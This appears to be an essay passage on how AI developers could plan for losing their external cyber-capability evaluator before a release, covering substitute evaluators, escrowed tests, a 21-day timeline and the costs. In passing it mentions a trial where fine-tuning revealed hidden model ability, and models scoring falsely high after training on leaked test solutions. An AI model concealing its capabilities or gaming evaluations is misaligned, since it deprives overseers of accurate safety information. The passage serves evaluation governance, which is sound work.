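Andersen's clients had two advantages that AI developers lack. Four other firms with thousands of partners could do the same job, and all of them followed the same accounting and auditing standards. A developer that loses the evaluator that tests its models for hacking ability may find one or two possible replacements, each with different tests.

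### An exit plan for the last three weeks

Suppose a developer loses its cyber evaluator 21 days before it plans to release a model. British banks must already plan for this kind of loss, which is called a stressed exit. Finding a new evaluator, negotiating a contract and vetting its staff could easily take most of the three weeks, even though the simulations may take only a few days. The developer therefore has to do most of this preparation in advance.

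The plan should begin with specific triggers, such as the evaluator closing, withdrawing, suffering a serious security breach, agreeing to a takeover by a rival developer or missing a delivery date by more than two days. A fault in the evaluator's test environment needs a separate trigger because, unlike insolvency, it may invalidate results that the developer already has.

The developer should choose a substitute partly for its differences from the main evaluator. The best candidate would have its own environment, staff and test questions, and would practise once a year on a model the developer had already released. It should also promise to have staff available. Suppose four developers with releases due in the same month all name the same substitute, which tests one model at a time and needs ten days for each. If it starts on day 3, the first developer gets its results by the end of day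 12, but the second has to wait until day 22, after its planned release.

The developer and substitute evaluator should sign terms on confidentiality, publication and containment in advance. The developer can also vet the substitute's staff and create their accounts, but leave them switched off. The substitute must have enough access for the test, which for a hacking test means a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Access should also include permission to train the model on a few examples, since this training revealed hidden ability in the AISI trial.

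Apollo Research argues for giving evaluators earlier access to models. This would also reduce the damage if a developer's evaluator failed before finishing the last round, because the developer would already have some outside results.

The original evaluator should put its test materials in escrow with a neutral organisation, which holds a copy and releases it under agreed conditions. The copy should include the tasks, solutions, scoring software and a written description of the environment. The escrow holder should send it only to the substitute, because a developer with the solutions could train its model on them, even by accident. If a faulty environment made the exit necessary, the substitute should run the tasks in its own environment to avoid reproducing the fault.

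Government testers can provide another backup. AISI can already switch off developers' cyber filters for its tests, so it would not have to negotiate that access from scratch. The developer should agree with AISI or CAISI on a short set of tests for emergencies. Neither should be the only backup, because AISI paused its own riskiest cyber tests during the 2026 disruption.

| Day | Action |
|---|---|
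| 0 | A named safety officer declares the exit and tells the board |
| 1 | The developer cuts off the old evaluator's access and collects its finished results |
| 2 | The substitute's accounts go live, the escrow holder sends the tests, and the government tester receives notice |
| 3–5 | The substitute checks its environment and tests two older models for comparison |
| 6–12 | The substitute tests the new model |
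| 13–15 | The substitute writes its report, and the developer corrects factual errors |
| 16 | A release committee decides whether to release, narrow or delay |
| 21 | Planned release |

The committee's members should not be responsible for meeting the launch date. If the substitute has not finished by day 16, the committee should assume that the model has the dangerous hacking ability the missing test was meant to detect. The developer could then delay, or release the model only to vetted customers with its strongest cyber safeguards. A good result on an internal test would not be enough for a full release.

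The SEC's treatment of Andersen's clients suggests conditions for a narrower release. The developer would state prominently in the system card that no outsider had completed a cyber test, and would have 60 days to publish one or withdraw the model. A small update to a model that outsiders had already tested could qualify, but not a model with a large jump in ability, just as a company new to the stock market could not file unaudited accounts. A model that anyone can download would also not qualify, because the developer could not withdraw it.

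### What the plan costs

Keeping a second evaluator ready means paying for work that the developer may never need. Suppose the retainer and yearly practice test cost $500,000, and an unplanned delay would cost $20 million. The plan pays for itself commercially if the chance of losing an evaluator at a bad moment is at least:

$500,000 ÷ $20 million = 2.5 per cent a year

One fault disrupted hacking tests for several developers in 2026, so 2.5 per cent doesn't seem high. The calculation also leaves out the harm an untested model could do to other people, which is the main reason for testing. A smaller developer might still struggle to pay for a substitute, but it could reduce the cost by sharing one with companies that have different release dates.

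Giving more people access to an unreleased model also raises the chance of a leak. If each evaluator had a 3 per cent chance of a serious leak every year, using two would raise the chance of at least one to 5.9 per cent. Disabling the substitute's accounts between exercises would make the increase much smaller. The substitute could also practise on released models, though it would still need the versions with reduced safeguards for a realistic rehearsal.

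Escrowed tests are also a target for theft, because a thief could sell unpublished software vulnerabilities, and a model that had learned leaked solutions would get a misleadingly high score. The escrow holder can keep the materials offline and split the key with the evaluator's lawyers. An evaluator could also keep its most sensitive vulnerabilities out of escrow and deposit instructions for building equivalent tasks, but a substitute evaluator would need more time and might produce an easier test.

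Changing evaluators also makes results harder to compare over time. Suppose the old evaluator gave two earlier models scores of 40 and 60, and the substitute gives them 25 and 45. If the 15-point gap is constant, a new model that scores 50 on the substitute's test would probably have scored about 65 on the old one. Two models are too few to establish that the gap is constant, particularly for a new model stronger than both.

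More comparisons would help, but they can be risky. AISI's incident in July happened while it was comparing an old simulated network with a new one, using 122 runs of seven models. A developer could do most of its comparisons on sealed networks, but it would learn less about how the models behave with internet access.
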